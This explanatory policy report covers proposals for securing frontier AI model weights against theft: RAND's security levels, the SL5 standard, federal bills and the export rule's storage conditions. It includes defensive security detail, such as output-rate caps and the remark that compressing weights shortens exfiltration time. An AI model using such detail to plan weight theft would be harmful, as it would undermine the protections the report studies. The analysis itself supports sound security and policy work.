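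RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) later extended the levels to the techniques that improve models or make them cheaper to build, using the same five attacker classes. A thief can learn some of these techniques from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so securing servers does much less to protect them. The experts consulted for the report worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference. The report treats protection for weights and techniques as separate choices, and suggests that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques. A federal standard for weights alone would not be enough to protect the techniques.

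### The SL5 standard

In 2024, RAND said that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants American AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, Lisa Thiergart leads the project with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive.

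Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a first draft of the requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, dated March 2026. They worked with a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier AI companies and government specialists. They thanked OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former NSA cybersecurity director, among others, but noted that the acknowledgment did not imply endorsement.

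The draft is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53. The web edition, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), lists 43 controls in 10 families as of its 4 June 2026 update. Eleven concern system and communications protection, nine concern the supply chain, and the rest cover areas such as staff screening, physical access and software integrity.

Each entry reprints a control from NIST, and most then fill in details that NIST leaves to the user or add guidance. For instance, one NIST control requires an organisation to "prevent the exfiltration of information" without specifying how. Thiergart and colleagues added a requirement for hardware that physically caps the flow of data out of any system holding the weights. They let each company set the cap according to the size of its models and the threats it faces.

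The same cap shapes the design of the whole network. The weights are kept in "weight enclaves", sealed sections of a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run in an enclave, so researchers can type in commands and experiment freely only elsewhere on the network, where AI models can also run experiments in confined environments. Each enclave must fit within one facility and cannot connect directly to another enclave. If a transfer would exceed the cap, staff must carry the data on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledged that these restrictions might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

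They started with requirements that take years to prepare:

- **Facilities.** Buildings follow the rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms holding their most sensitive secrets. Outer walls block radio signals, entrances have two sets of interlocking doors, and nobody may bring in a wireless device.
- **Hardware.** AI chips must be able to shut out the computer that hosts them, encrypt what they send to each other and resist physical tampering. Designers have to build in these features before manufacture. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on the host's processor for part of this protection.
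- **Staff.** Companies sort jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Applicants complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for government clearances, and those in the most sensitive jobs undergo fresh screening every 13 months. Two people cleared to the top level must be present whenever anyone is in the secure area.

This is only part of SL5. The complete version will build on the Defense Department's existing requirements for classified cloud systems, and later drafts will show how the two fit together.

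The draft's main use case is a company close to automating AI research. Such a company might earn more by using its best model in-house than by selling access to it, which makes a sealed network more plausible. But the network contains no public-facing systems, so the standard does not protect a model that serves customers over the internet. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* includes a design for running models securely that companies could build with proven technology. The design's fixed software and limited connections make it suitable for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects, but not for most commercial services.

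The timetable may also be too slow. Thiergart and colleagues cited OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, who thought AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor. If either forecast is right, the most valuable models could be built before the facilities meant to hold them are ready.

The standard has no legal force, and NIST did not write it. NIST's own AI overlays are also voluntary. The SL5 Task Force does have contact with NIST, however. *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a profile on the site of the research training programme MATS, mentions work with NIST and AI companies on voluntary industry standards. According to MATS, the team is also building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with AI companies.

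### A national programme to reach SL5

A company cannot meet the whole SL5 standard by spending more, because some of the technology does not exist and some of the expertise is inside the government. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Institute for Progress in 2025, Nevo asked the federal government to supply both. Nevo, the lead researcher on RAND's study of model weights, argued that competition between AI companies would keep them from investing enough on their own.

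The White House would coordinate the programme over two to three years. The NSA and CISA would share techniques for finding flaws in the enormous codebases AI companies use. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and to prove mathematically that programs behave as intended. Where secrecy allows, other agencies would release government technology for making hardware tamper-resistant. The Bureau of Industry and Security would map the supply chains for AI hardware and software.

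Nevo wanted CISA and the Defense Department's counterintelligence agency to design a screening process for people with access to sensitive systems. The screening might require exceptions to employment law, and Nevo cited the nuclear industry as a precedent for these. Intelligence agencies would brief companies on foreign threats and speed up clearances for key staff.

The most expensive item is a secure data centre. The Defense or Energy Department would start with small pilot sites that could run models but not train them from scratch. They could also provide emergency protection for a model found to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale facilities would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as they run the Energy Department's national laboratories.

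Nevo proposed that the government develop the tools now and decide later whether to require them, pay companies to adopt them or leave adoption voluntary. This avoids an immediate argument over regulation, and it makes sense to find out whether SL5 is achievable before making it compulsory. But it does not ensure that anyone will use the tools, and a company under commercial pressure could decline to adopt them just when its models became worth stealing.

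In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) suggested that the government could offer cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations to companies that reached a given security level. This would require defining each level precisely enough to decide which companies qualify, and RAND's benchmarks are not yet that precise.

### Objections to the levels

The levels depend heavily on expert judgment. Some experts gave RAND ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the researchers had to estimate the centre of opinion, and the resulting scores are not strict averages. Nobody has shown by experiment that a company with every SL3 control would stop a criminal syndicate. Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, 14 worked at frontier AI companies. They know the systems well, but their employers would bear the burden of strict rules, and the most disputed controls at SL4 and SL5 were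 those expected to do the most damage to productivity, collaboration and company culture.

RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. At one extreme, some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker. At the other, some thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top state operation. The case for writing RAND's lists into a federal standard is therefore strongest for the lower levels, which would protect least against foreign intelligence services.

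RAND rejected scores that contradicted known cases, but it argues that relying on public cases alone would systematically underestimate the strongest attackers. This is a good reason to consult experts, but it doesn't show that their lists of controls are right. Nevo's programme includes a better test, in which the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. The results could show which controls slow down a capable state, although much of the evidence would probably remain classified.

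AI may also change what each class of attacker can do, and Nevo expects it to strengthen those with few resources. RAND's definitions can in principle account for this because they compare an operation's capability to that of a team of a given size. A lone hacker whose AI tools did the work of ten professionals would belong in the third class. The lists of controls would still need revision if the tools made difficult attack methods easy.

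Some critics doubt that any list of security measures could stop a determined major power. RAND pointed out that several American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches, so protecting weights like top-secret material would not guarantee their safety. Thiergart conceded that SL5 is very hard to reach, but replied that companies can still make an attack much more expensive. RAND's attacker classes support her point, since the leading states can each mount more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. A foreign government would therefore have to choose between the weights of a company at SL4 and the other targets it wants most.

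Some of the SL5 standard's requirements depend on things that companies cannot yet do. For example, companies must screen all outside data for content designed to corrupt or manipulate their models, but Thiergart and colleagues admitted that the best available methods fail against sophisticated attackers. For now, the standard requires companies to hold the data in a separate area, have people review suspicious items and fund better detection.

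Thiergart and colleagues were also unsure whether private background checks could ever be good enough to catch a foreign agent, and thought companies might need the government's help. Yet Thiergart had argued in her talk that government clearances were too slow for the AI industry, which employs many technical staff who are not US citizens. She also thought that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. She proposed adapting government methods where possible and inventing new ones elsewhere. The standard's sensitivity levels are an attempt at this, but they cannot give a company access to intelligence files on the people it hires.

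## Binding rules set by a new federal office or a regulator

RAND's security levels are voluntary, as is everything NIST and CISA have published on weights. Several proposals since 2023 would make security standards mandatory. Most would have Congress create an office, usually in the Commerce Department, with the power to set requirements for frontier developers and penalise those that fall short. None had become law by early December 2026. The closest the government came to imposing such requirements was a draft regulation that would have made companies describe their security but not improve it.

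### The case for compulsion

The economic argument for binding rules is that a developer bears only part of the harm from a theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business and do $9 billion of harm to other people. A new control costs $50 million a year and cuts the annual chance of theft from 4% to 1%. That reduction is worth $30 million a year to the developer (0.03 × $1 billion), so a developer that considered only its own finances would reject the control. For society as a whole, the reduction is worth $300 million a year (0.03 × $10 billion), which is six times the cost of the control.

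The gap is probably widest for theft by foreign states, because an intelligence service that quietly copies a model and uses it for espionage may never take any customers from the developer.

Competition makes this worse. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) argued in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, that companies racing to build better models may see security as a costly constraint that slows them down. A company may also have a reason to spend less on security if it believes its rivals are not spending. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". He was writing about the risks of AI in general, but the incentive to skimp on security is the same. A rule that binds every competitor removes the disadvantage a company faces when it takes more care over security than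 its rivals.

Another worry is that companies will drop their promises. Mitch and colleagues saw no assurance that developers would follow their published policies when these conflicted with their commercial interests. The policies also differ in how they assess models, when they call for more security and which controls they apply. Some companies have published much less than others, and Meta's chief AI scientist once called fears of societal threats from advanced AI "preposterously ridiculous". Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, drew on the history of social media in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He argued that Congress had already seen what happens when it leaves technology companies to regulate themselves, and that only legislation could bind all of them.

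Developers have strong commercial reasons to guard their most valuable property, and many have more money and technical skill than the agencies that would supervise them. Several have published security frameworks without any law requiring it. This is a good argument that developers will defend themselves against criminals and rival firms without binding rules. The argument is much weaker for the top two of RAND's attacker classes, because defending against them is expensive and much of the benefit goes to other people.

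### Early calls for a regulator

Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee in April 2023 that the government would need a regulatory approach to the largest and most capable models. He said it should be able to stop developers from sharing them freely around the world and to demand security guarantees before the models are deployed. His brief suggestion did not specify which agency would be in charge, who would check the guarantees, or what would happen to a company that broke them.

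In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues proposed a more detailed structure. They argued that regulation needed a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting to show officials what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. A supervisory authority could have the power to fine companies, or the government could require a licence to deploy a frontier model and perhaps to develop one. The rules would cover models that might be capable enough to severely endanger public safety. One simple test they suggested was whether training had used more than 10²⁶ operations (individual computer calculations).

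They argued for regulation before release partly because a dangerous model can spread beyond anyone's control, including through theft. But their initial list of standards concentrated on assessing a model's dangers, letting outsiders scrutinise it and monitoring it after release, and did not amount to a security baseline for weights.

Two proposals in 2024 were much stricter. Gladstone AI, a small company that advises governments on AI risk, wrote an action plan commissioned by the State Department, though it did not represent the department's views. The plan called for a new regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, to license the training and deployment of models above certain levels of computing power, with civil and criminal liability for violations. It also raised the possibility of banning companies from publishing the weights of powerful models. The Center for AI Policy,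 an advocacy group in Washington, then drafted a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill's regulator, which had the same name, would have sorted AI systems by level of concern, required permits for the most worrying ones and held emergency powers to stop dangerous work.

Licensing is a powerful way to protect weights because a regulator can refuse a licence before training begins, when there are no weights to steal. It is also the most intrusive way, because a mistaken refusal or a slow decision can stop a harmless project.

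### The duty to report under Biden's order

Section 4.2 of Biden's October 2023 order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, dual-use foundation models. The reports had to cover the companies' training plans, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers, and the results of their safety tests. The reports also had to cover who owned and held the model weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected the weights.

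Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president steer industry and gather information about it for national defence.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed a regulation to make this reporting routine. A company that expected to cross the threshold within six months would notify the bureau each quarter and then answer detailed questions, including some about how it protected its weights. The bureau thought the rule would affect no more than 15 companies.

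The proposal set no minimum level of protection, so a company could have complied by truthfully reporting that it kept its weights on an unencrypted laptop. The reports might still have been useful, because officials would have learned which developers were furthest behind and could have offered help or asked Congress for stronger powers. Companies might also have tightened their security before describing it to the government. But the bureau would have gathered descriptions of every leading developer's defences in one place, a collection that a foreign intelligence service would want.

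Commerce never issued a final rule, and Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 removed the instruction behind it. The Defense Production Act remains in force, so a later president could use it to try again. But a successor can quickly revoke an executive order, which helps explain why most advocates of binding rules look to Congress.

### The Romney bill

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent, proposed federal oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of frontier models. According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Reed's office, an agency or a federal coordinating body would oversee the safeguards, which would apply only to the largest and most advanced models. The senators were concerned with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear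 threats, and wanted the government to reconsider the safeguards regularly as technology and threats changed.

They turned the framework into a bill that December, with Senator Maggie Hassan as a fifth sponsor. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have given Commerce 180 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, run by a Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience. Eight agencies, including the NSA, CISA and NIST, would each lend it at least one employee for at least a year. The office could also hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on pay and appointments, making it easier to compete with AI companies for staff.

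The bill covered models that were trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, were either broadly capable or designed for a field such as biology or cyber operations, and were accessible to users in the United States. The office would set up reporting procedures, evaluate models and review them before deployment. Separate sections provided for cybersecurity standards for developers of covered models, and for enforcement and penalties.

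The third condition could have left weights unprotected before a model's release. A developer's researchers may use its newest model for months before any customer sees it, and the weights are already worth stealing then. Whether such a model is "accessible to users" depends on whether employees count as users. The bill's definition of a developer includes someone who takes steps to start training a covered model, which suggests that the senators meant to cover earlier stages, but a company could have argued that a model used only internally did not meet the condition.

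The bill's threshold was high but attainable. It defined a covered data centre as one with very fast connections and a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A data centre running at that speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days. Fixed thresholds become outdated as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation. To account for this, the bill directed the commerce secretary to consider changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could do. But AI can change a lot in two years, and the secretary could only recommend that Congress change the definition.

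The senators introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

### RAND's government-enforced model

In 2025, Mitch and colleagues at RAND published the fullest design for a regulator focused specifically on security. They studied how the United States enforces security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They then sketched several ways to govern frontier AI. In the strictest, Congress would create an AI Safety and Security Institute within the Commerce Department, with regulatory powers that NIST's similarly named AI center has never had.

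A developer of a high-risk general-purpose model would first register it and submit a self-assessment. The institute would assign the model to a risk tier, using suggested thresholds based on the computation used in training. The developer would write a security plan, and the institute would review it, inspect the company and decide whether to approve the plan.

Supervision would continue after approval. The company would report security incidents and file a risk report every quarter. Officials would audit the company and visit in person, and government teams would run their own penetration tests. Employees who reported problems would have legal protection, which matters because only a few engineers may know that their company has ignored part of its plan.

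The requirements would combine prescriptive, outcome-based and risk-informed rules. They would include goals for stopping theft by nation states and draw on any suitable standards NIST had developed. The proposal does not specify detailed controls because the field was still changing. RAND's earlier security levels are an obvious starting point.

A company that failed to comply would normally start with a corrective action plan. The institute could impose civil penalties that rose with the seriousness of the violation, suspend the company's operations and announce the violation publicly.

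Some of these sanctions fit weight security better than others. Publicizing a weakness may shame a company into spending more on security, but it also shows thieves where to look, so the institute would need to delay an announcement until the company had fixed the weakness. A company that is suspended and stops serving customers still has its weights, but has less income to pay for guarding them. A suspension order would therefore have to specify what happens to the files, for example by requiring the company to move them to storage with no network connection.

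The tiers are also a weakness because they are based on computation, which is easy to measure and can be estimated before training, but is a rough guide to danger. A company might distil a large model into a much smaller one that keeps many of the same abilities. If the regulator counted only the computation used to train the smaller model, that model could fall into a lower tier with weaker protection, although a thief might find it more convenient because it is cheaper to run.

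Mitch and colleagues rated this model high on security and likely compliance, but low on sparing the industry a burden. These ratings are judgments based on experience elsewhere. They seem plausible, since a legal duty that covers every high-risk developer should reach companies that would never volunteer. But the high security rating depends on the institute having enough skilled people, and the researchers listed institutional capacity among the things such regimes need to work well. They did not recommend this option over the others. They thought strict rules might be warranted if policymakers believed that frontier AI could become catastrophically dangerous, and lighter arrangements if they did not.

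### From advice to hazard levels, 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, House members of both parties introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which told the NSA to write a playbook for defending advanced AI against theft. The playbook would address the problem directly, but developers would not have to follow it. That autumn, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI before deployment. Their bill would have let the department ask developers for materials that could include the weights. Having the weights would help officials test a model thoroughly, but it would also create another copy to protect, in a building the developer did not control.

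By September 2026 senators were considering a looser binding rule. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described talks on a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Applied to weights, this would be an outcome-based requirement that left the outcome largely undefined. It would be quick to pass and slow to go out of date, but "reasonable" raises the same difficulty as "appropriately secure" did in the 2023 pledges. Unlike under the pledges, however, an official could ask for proof, so the company's own view of what was reasonable would no longer be final.

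Congress did not act in September 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. On 29 September the heads of leading AI companies instead signed a voluntary accord on frontier model safety with Trump. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for future legislation and executive action. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presented them as a response to catastrophic risks and other harms from AI.

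A more concrete plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), appeared in November and names no author or sponsor. It objects that companies now decide for themselves "which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough". Nuclear facilities, by contrast, fall into hazard categories, each with required safeguards.

Under the framework, NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would set similar levels for AI, each with its own safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, along with a plan for putting them into effect.

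RAND's security levels don't include a way to decide which models need which level. A hazard scale would provide one. Together, they could produce a usable rule, such as requiring SL4 protection for any model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. The agencies would still need reliable tests of what a model can do, and six months is very little time. NIST took nine months to produce its first draft on misuse risk, which was a voluntary document from a single agency.

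Federal examiners would work inside the companies developing the most advanced models, as they do at major banks and nuclear power plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, review safeguards during development, and test whether those safeguards protected each model from theft. The framework would limit them to national security, excluding content moderation and business decisions. In practice, security and business decisions are hard to separate, because limiting how many researchers can access the weights also changes how a company does research.

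The framework's penalties are less complete than its other provisions. Its rules for AI in high-risk military and intelligence missions would make companies liable for harm if they knowingly concealed serious risks, recklessly disregarded warning signs or misrepresented their systems. But the framework does not specify a penalty for a company that fails to protect the weights of a purely commercial model, so an examiner might find a serious weakness at such a company and have no stated way to make it act.

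### The three bills of December 2026

By early December Congress had three substantial proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), written for the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main requirement | Who checks |
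|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Models must meet safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing a model | Third-party assessors |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Third-party assessors |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these proposals with sponsors from both parties. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and it would let the commerce secretary block the release of an unacceptably dangerous model. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues called this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how quickly AI is advancing.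 RAND thought defences against the strongest states might take five years, so a developer that waited for the law before starting work would probably not be ready.

An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, gives a better idea of how enforcement could work. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), an under secretary would license assessors, and each very large developer would have to retain one. The assessor would continually judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day, enforceable by the US attorney general and by state attorneys general who had opted in.

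A single violation that lasted a month could therefore cost about $30 million. That could ruin a small company, but a leading developer might reasonably decide that delaying a new model would cost more, and pay the penalty. Penalties for separate violations would add up, so a regulator would have more leverage if it treated each unprotected copy of the weights as a separate violation.

The July text of the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and excluded sharing it mainly for development or evaluation. Under that definition, a duty that began at deployment would start too late to prevent the theft of an unreleased model. At least one of the bill's requirements would apply earlier, because large developers would have to report catastrophic risks even from models they used only internally.

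*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the July bill, noted that companies would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and that three of the four triggers for a report did not require harm to have occurred. This is the right approach to theft, because copying a file does not by itself injure anyone. If the law required a report only after an injury, officials would not learn of the theft until someone had used the stolen model.

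All three bills include the power to block a release. This would protect the public from a developer that decides to release a dangerous model, but it does little against theft, because a thief can take the weights on the day training ends. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would also test models before internal use, but the weights would already exist by then. To protect the weights properly, a regulator would have to include storage and access rules in its standards and check compliance before training started. Practice 3.2 in NIST's first draft had the right timing but was not binding.

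### Cost and competition with China

Strict security costs money and slows researchers down. While Hawley and Blumenthal were promoting their bill, the White House warned that heavy regulation could slow innovation and make the United States less competitive with China, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Mitch and colleagues took the same concern seriously. Strict requirements could slow even rich developers, while their Chinese competitors might face nothing comparable.

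Supporters of regulation can answer that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model's weights. The strength of this argument depends on how likely theft is, how much the controls reduce that risk, and how long they delay the developer. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of China, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. If the chance of theft is 50%, the expected lead is three months. Controls that delay the developer by two months but cut the chance of theft to 10% raise the expected lead to 0.9 × 4, or 3.6 months. If the chance of theft without controls is only 30%, the expected lead is 4.2 months, and the same controls would reduce it to 3.6.

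These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But they show that two people who agree on how important it is to stay ahead of China can still disagree about regulation, because they differ on how likely a theft is and how much good the controls would do. The calculation also leaves out harm from other thieves, such as terrorists, and including it would strengthen the case for the controls.

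Inconsistent rules are another drawback. Londono (2026) replied to Cantwell's proposal in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. He thought a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it replaced state rules with a single national law. None of the three December bills would do this, because they would leave stronger state laws in place.

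### Small firms

Large companies can spread the cost of a secure data centre over far more revenue than start-ups can, so overly strict standards could keep new firms out and entrench the dominant ones. The sponsors of the 2024 U.S. Senate bill recognised this risk and included a statement that new requirements should not bar new entrants.

Proposals usually exempt small firms by setting a high threshold. Under that bill, a start-up that could not afford 10²⁶ operations of training would have had no duties for the models it trained itself. RAND's approach would adjust requirements to a company's risk and its capacity to meet them, and the FRONTIER Act requires assessments only of very large developers.

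Thresholds do not protect every small firm, however. The 2024 bill's definition of a developer included anyone who fine-tunes a covered model, that is, adapts a finished model with a little further training. A ten-person company that fine-tuned someone else's very large model could have become a covered developer. If the original weights were public, the company would then have faced security rules for files that anyone could download. A well-drafted law would exclude this case.

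A regulator should also limit how far it relaxes the rules for small companies. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is equally dangerous whether its developer has fifty employees or fifty thousand, and a thief will prefer the weaker target. If a small company holds such a model, it makes more sense for the government to help pay for its security, or to supply secure facilities of the kind Nevo proposed, than to accept weaker protection.

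### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise. Critics of AI regulation often suspect the largest companies of wanting rules that only they can afford to follow. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had been accused of this for advocating regulation. In November 2026 he went on to offer his own principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Schiff welcomed the largest companies' requests for regulation, though a sceptic could see them as a warning. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had several authors from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also listed capture among the risks of a licensing system.

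Weight security is especially exposed to regulatory capture. Most of the people who best understand how to protect frontier models work for the companies that own them, so a new office would have to consult these experts and would probably hire some. Officials would also have to keep security plans and test results secret, which would make it hard for outsiders to notice if the office became too lenient. Large developers might press for expensive rules to keep out competitors, or for vague rules they already met.

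The proposals contain some protections against company influence. The 2024 bill would have staffed its office partly with people on loan from the NSA and other agencies, whose careers do not depend on AI companies. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have had the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether the assessors remained independent of the companies they assessed. Government penetration tests, as in RAND's model, may be the best protection, because a company that has won over its regulator can still fail to keep out skilled attackers. Congress could have the results sent in secret to its intelligence committees, so that the office would not be the only body that knew about a failure.

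## Security conditions attached to contracts, exports and federal sites

Congress has not given any agency the power to set security rules for every frontier developer, but the federal government buys AI services, controls exports of sensitive technology and owns land suitable for data centres. It can therefore require companies to accept security terms in exchange for contracts, export approvals or the use of federal land. Companies that seek none of these would not be bound by the terms.

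Attaching security conditions to contracts, exports and the use of federal sites avoids much of the fight over a new regulator, because agencies can often act under powers they already have. The Biden administration tried this with exports and federal land in its last week in office. Congress ordered such conditions for Pentagon contracts in December 2025, and RAND researchers designed a version for federal purchases of AI in general.

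### The export control on closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to the government's list of controlled exports through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI diffusion rule. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until May to comply with most of it.

The control covered closed models (those whose weights the developer has not published) trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Anyone sending such weights to another country needed a licence, and this included weights trained abroad on advanced chips subject to American export law. BIS would refuse a licence by default unless the recipient was based in the United States or one of 18 listed partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. It reasoned that even one leak would be very hard to contain.

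BIS exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best published model, because a thief would gain little by stealing them. As published models improved, more closed models would have become exempt without BIS having to amend the rule.

Export law often treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. BIS waived this restriction for permanent employees of companies based in the United States or a listed partner country. Without the waiver, AI companies might have needed licences for many of their own researchers. However, the waiver also meant that the rule did very little about insiders in the United States.

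A company did not need the licence if the recipient was based in the United States or a partner country and would not keep the weights in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The facility storing the weights also had to meet three sets of security conditions. These are the most detailed requirements for protecting weights that a federal agency has put into a regulation.

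### What a storage site had to do

BIS wrote little of this from scratch. It borrowed most of the conditions from documents that other agencies had already published.

| Subject | Requirement | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Controls consistent with FedRAMP High, plus nine others | NIST's SP 800-53 |
| Sensitivity | Treat weights and secret training techniques as high-impact information | FIPS 199, a federal standard for classifying information |
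| Buildings | No windows in server areas, and either constant roving patrols or intruder detection with a 15-minute response | Partly the Defense Department's building criteria |
| AI systems | Every best practice in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | The NSA and its partner agencies |
| Model weights | Dedicated devices, limits on output and narrow interfaces | No named source |
| Staff | Vetting for foreign ties, and an insider-threat programme | Partly a CISA guide |

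FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, approves cloud services for government use. Its strictest level, High, has more than 400 controls. An independent assessor also had to certify every year that a site met the NIST requirements. The assessor had to be accredited by FedRAMP and have already certified a cloud provider at the High level. BIS could see the results and audit the site's records and facilities itself, but it did not have to build a large inspectorate first.

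Borrowing from existing guidance made the rule quicker to write and gave companies familiar documents to work from. It also turned voluntary guidance into law, as SIIA had warned could happen. Nine months after the NSA and its partners published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* as advice, BIS made it compulsory for these sites. Compliance with advice can be hard to audit because advice doesn't have to define exactly when a company has done enough.

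Some conditions applied specifically to weights. A site had to keep them on devices that no other organisation used. It also had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, and limit the data each one sent out to what its legitimate purpose required. If somebody could extract the weights through an interface within six months at the permitted rate, the site could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one for sending requests to the model, and had to review and secure that interface against extraction.

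For the two-terabyte file in the earlier example, that threshold is about one megabit per second. A link of one gigabit per second, which a busy commercial service might need, could carry the file in under five hours. The site could run such a link only with the extra protection.

This is a good way to write a requirement because an assessor can check the arithmetic, the limit changes with the size of the model, and the company chooses the equipment. Its main weakness is that BIS did not specify whether to count the original file or a compressed one. A thief who could compress the weights to a quarter of their size would need about six weeks instead of the calculated six months.

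The staffing conditions required sites to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or an arms-embargoed country. People who had worked for companies based in those places needed additional vetting for continuing ties. These rules are easy to apply when applicants list their past jobs honestly, but a foreign agent's CV would probably not show any such work.

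The finished text therefore mixed all three kinds of requirement. The ban on windows is prescriptive, the limit on output is closer to a required result, and BIS also told sites to analyse the threats they faced, their vulnerabilities, and the probability and consequences of an attack. Unlike RAND's levels, the text did not specify the class of attacker a site had to withstand, so a site could pass every check without anyone having decided whether it was supposed to stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

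### How the rule ended

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The storage conditions had a later deadline of 15 January 2026, so no site ever risked a penalty for failing to meet them. The rule shows how much detail federal drafters thought workable, but it provides no evidence on what the conditions would have cost or whether they would have prevented theft.

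Commerce called the diffusion rule rescinded, but it had only started the process of rescinding it. In a May 2026 legal decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, Congress's audit office, GAO, concluded that the rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the refusal to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that companies had to judge the risk of non-compliance for themselves, since the government generally has five years to bring an export case.

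A replacement for the diffusion rule was slow to arrive. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), the bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later. The bureau had planned to rescind parts of the diffusion rule and issue a more streamlined framework for exporting American AI technology.

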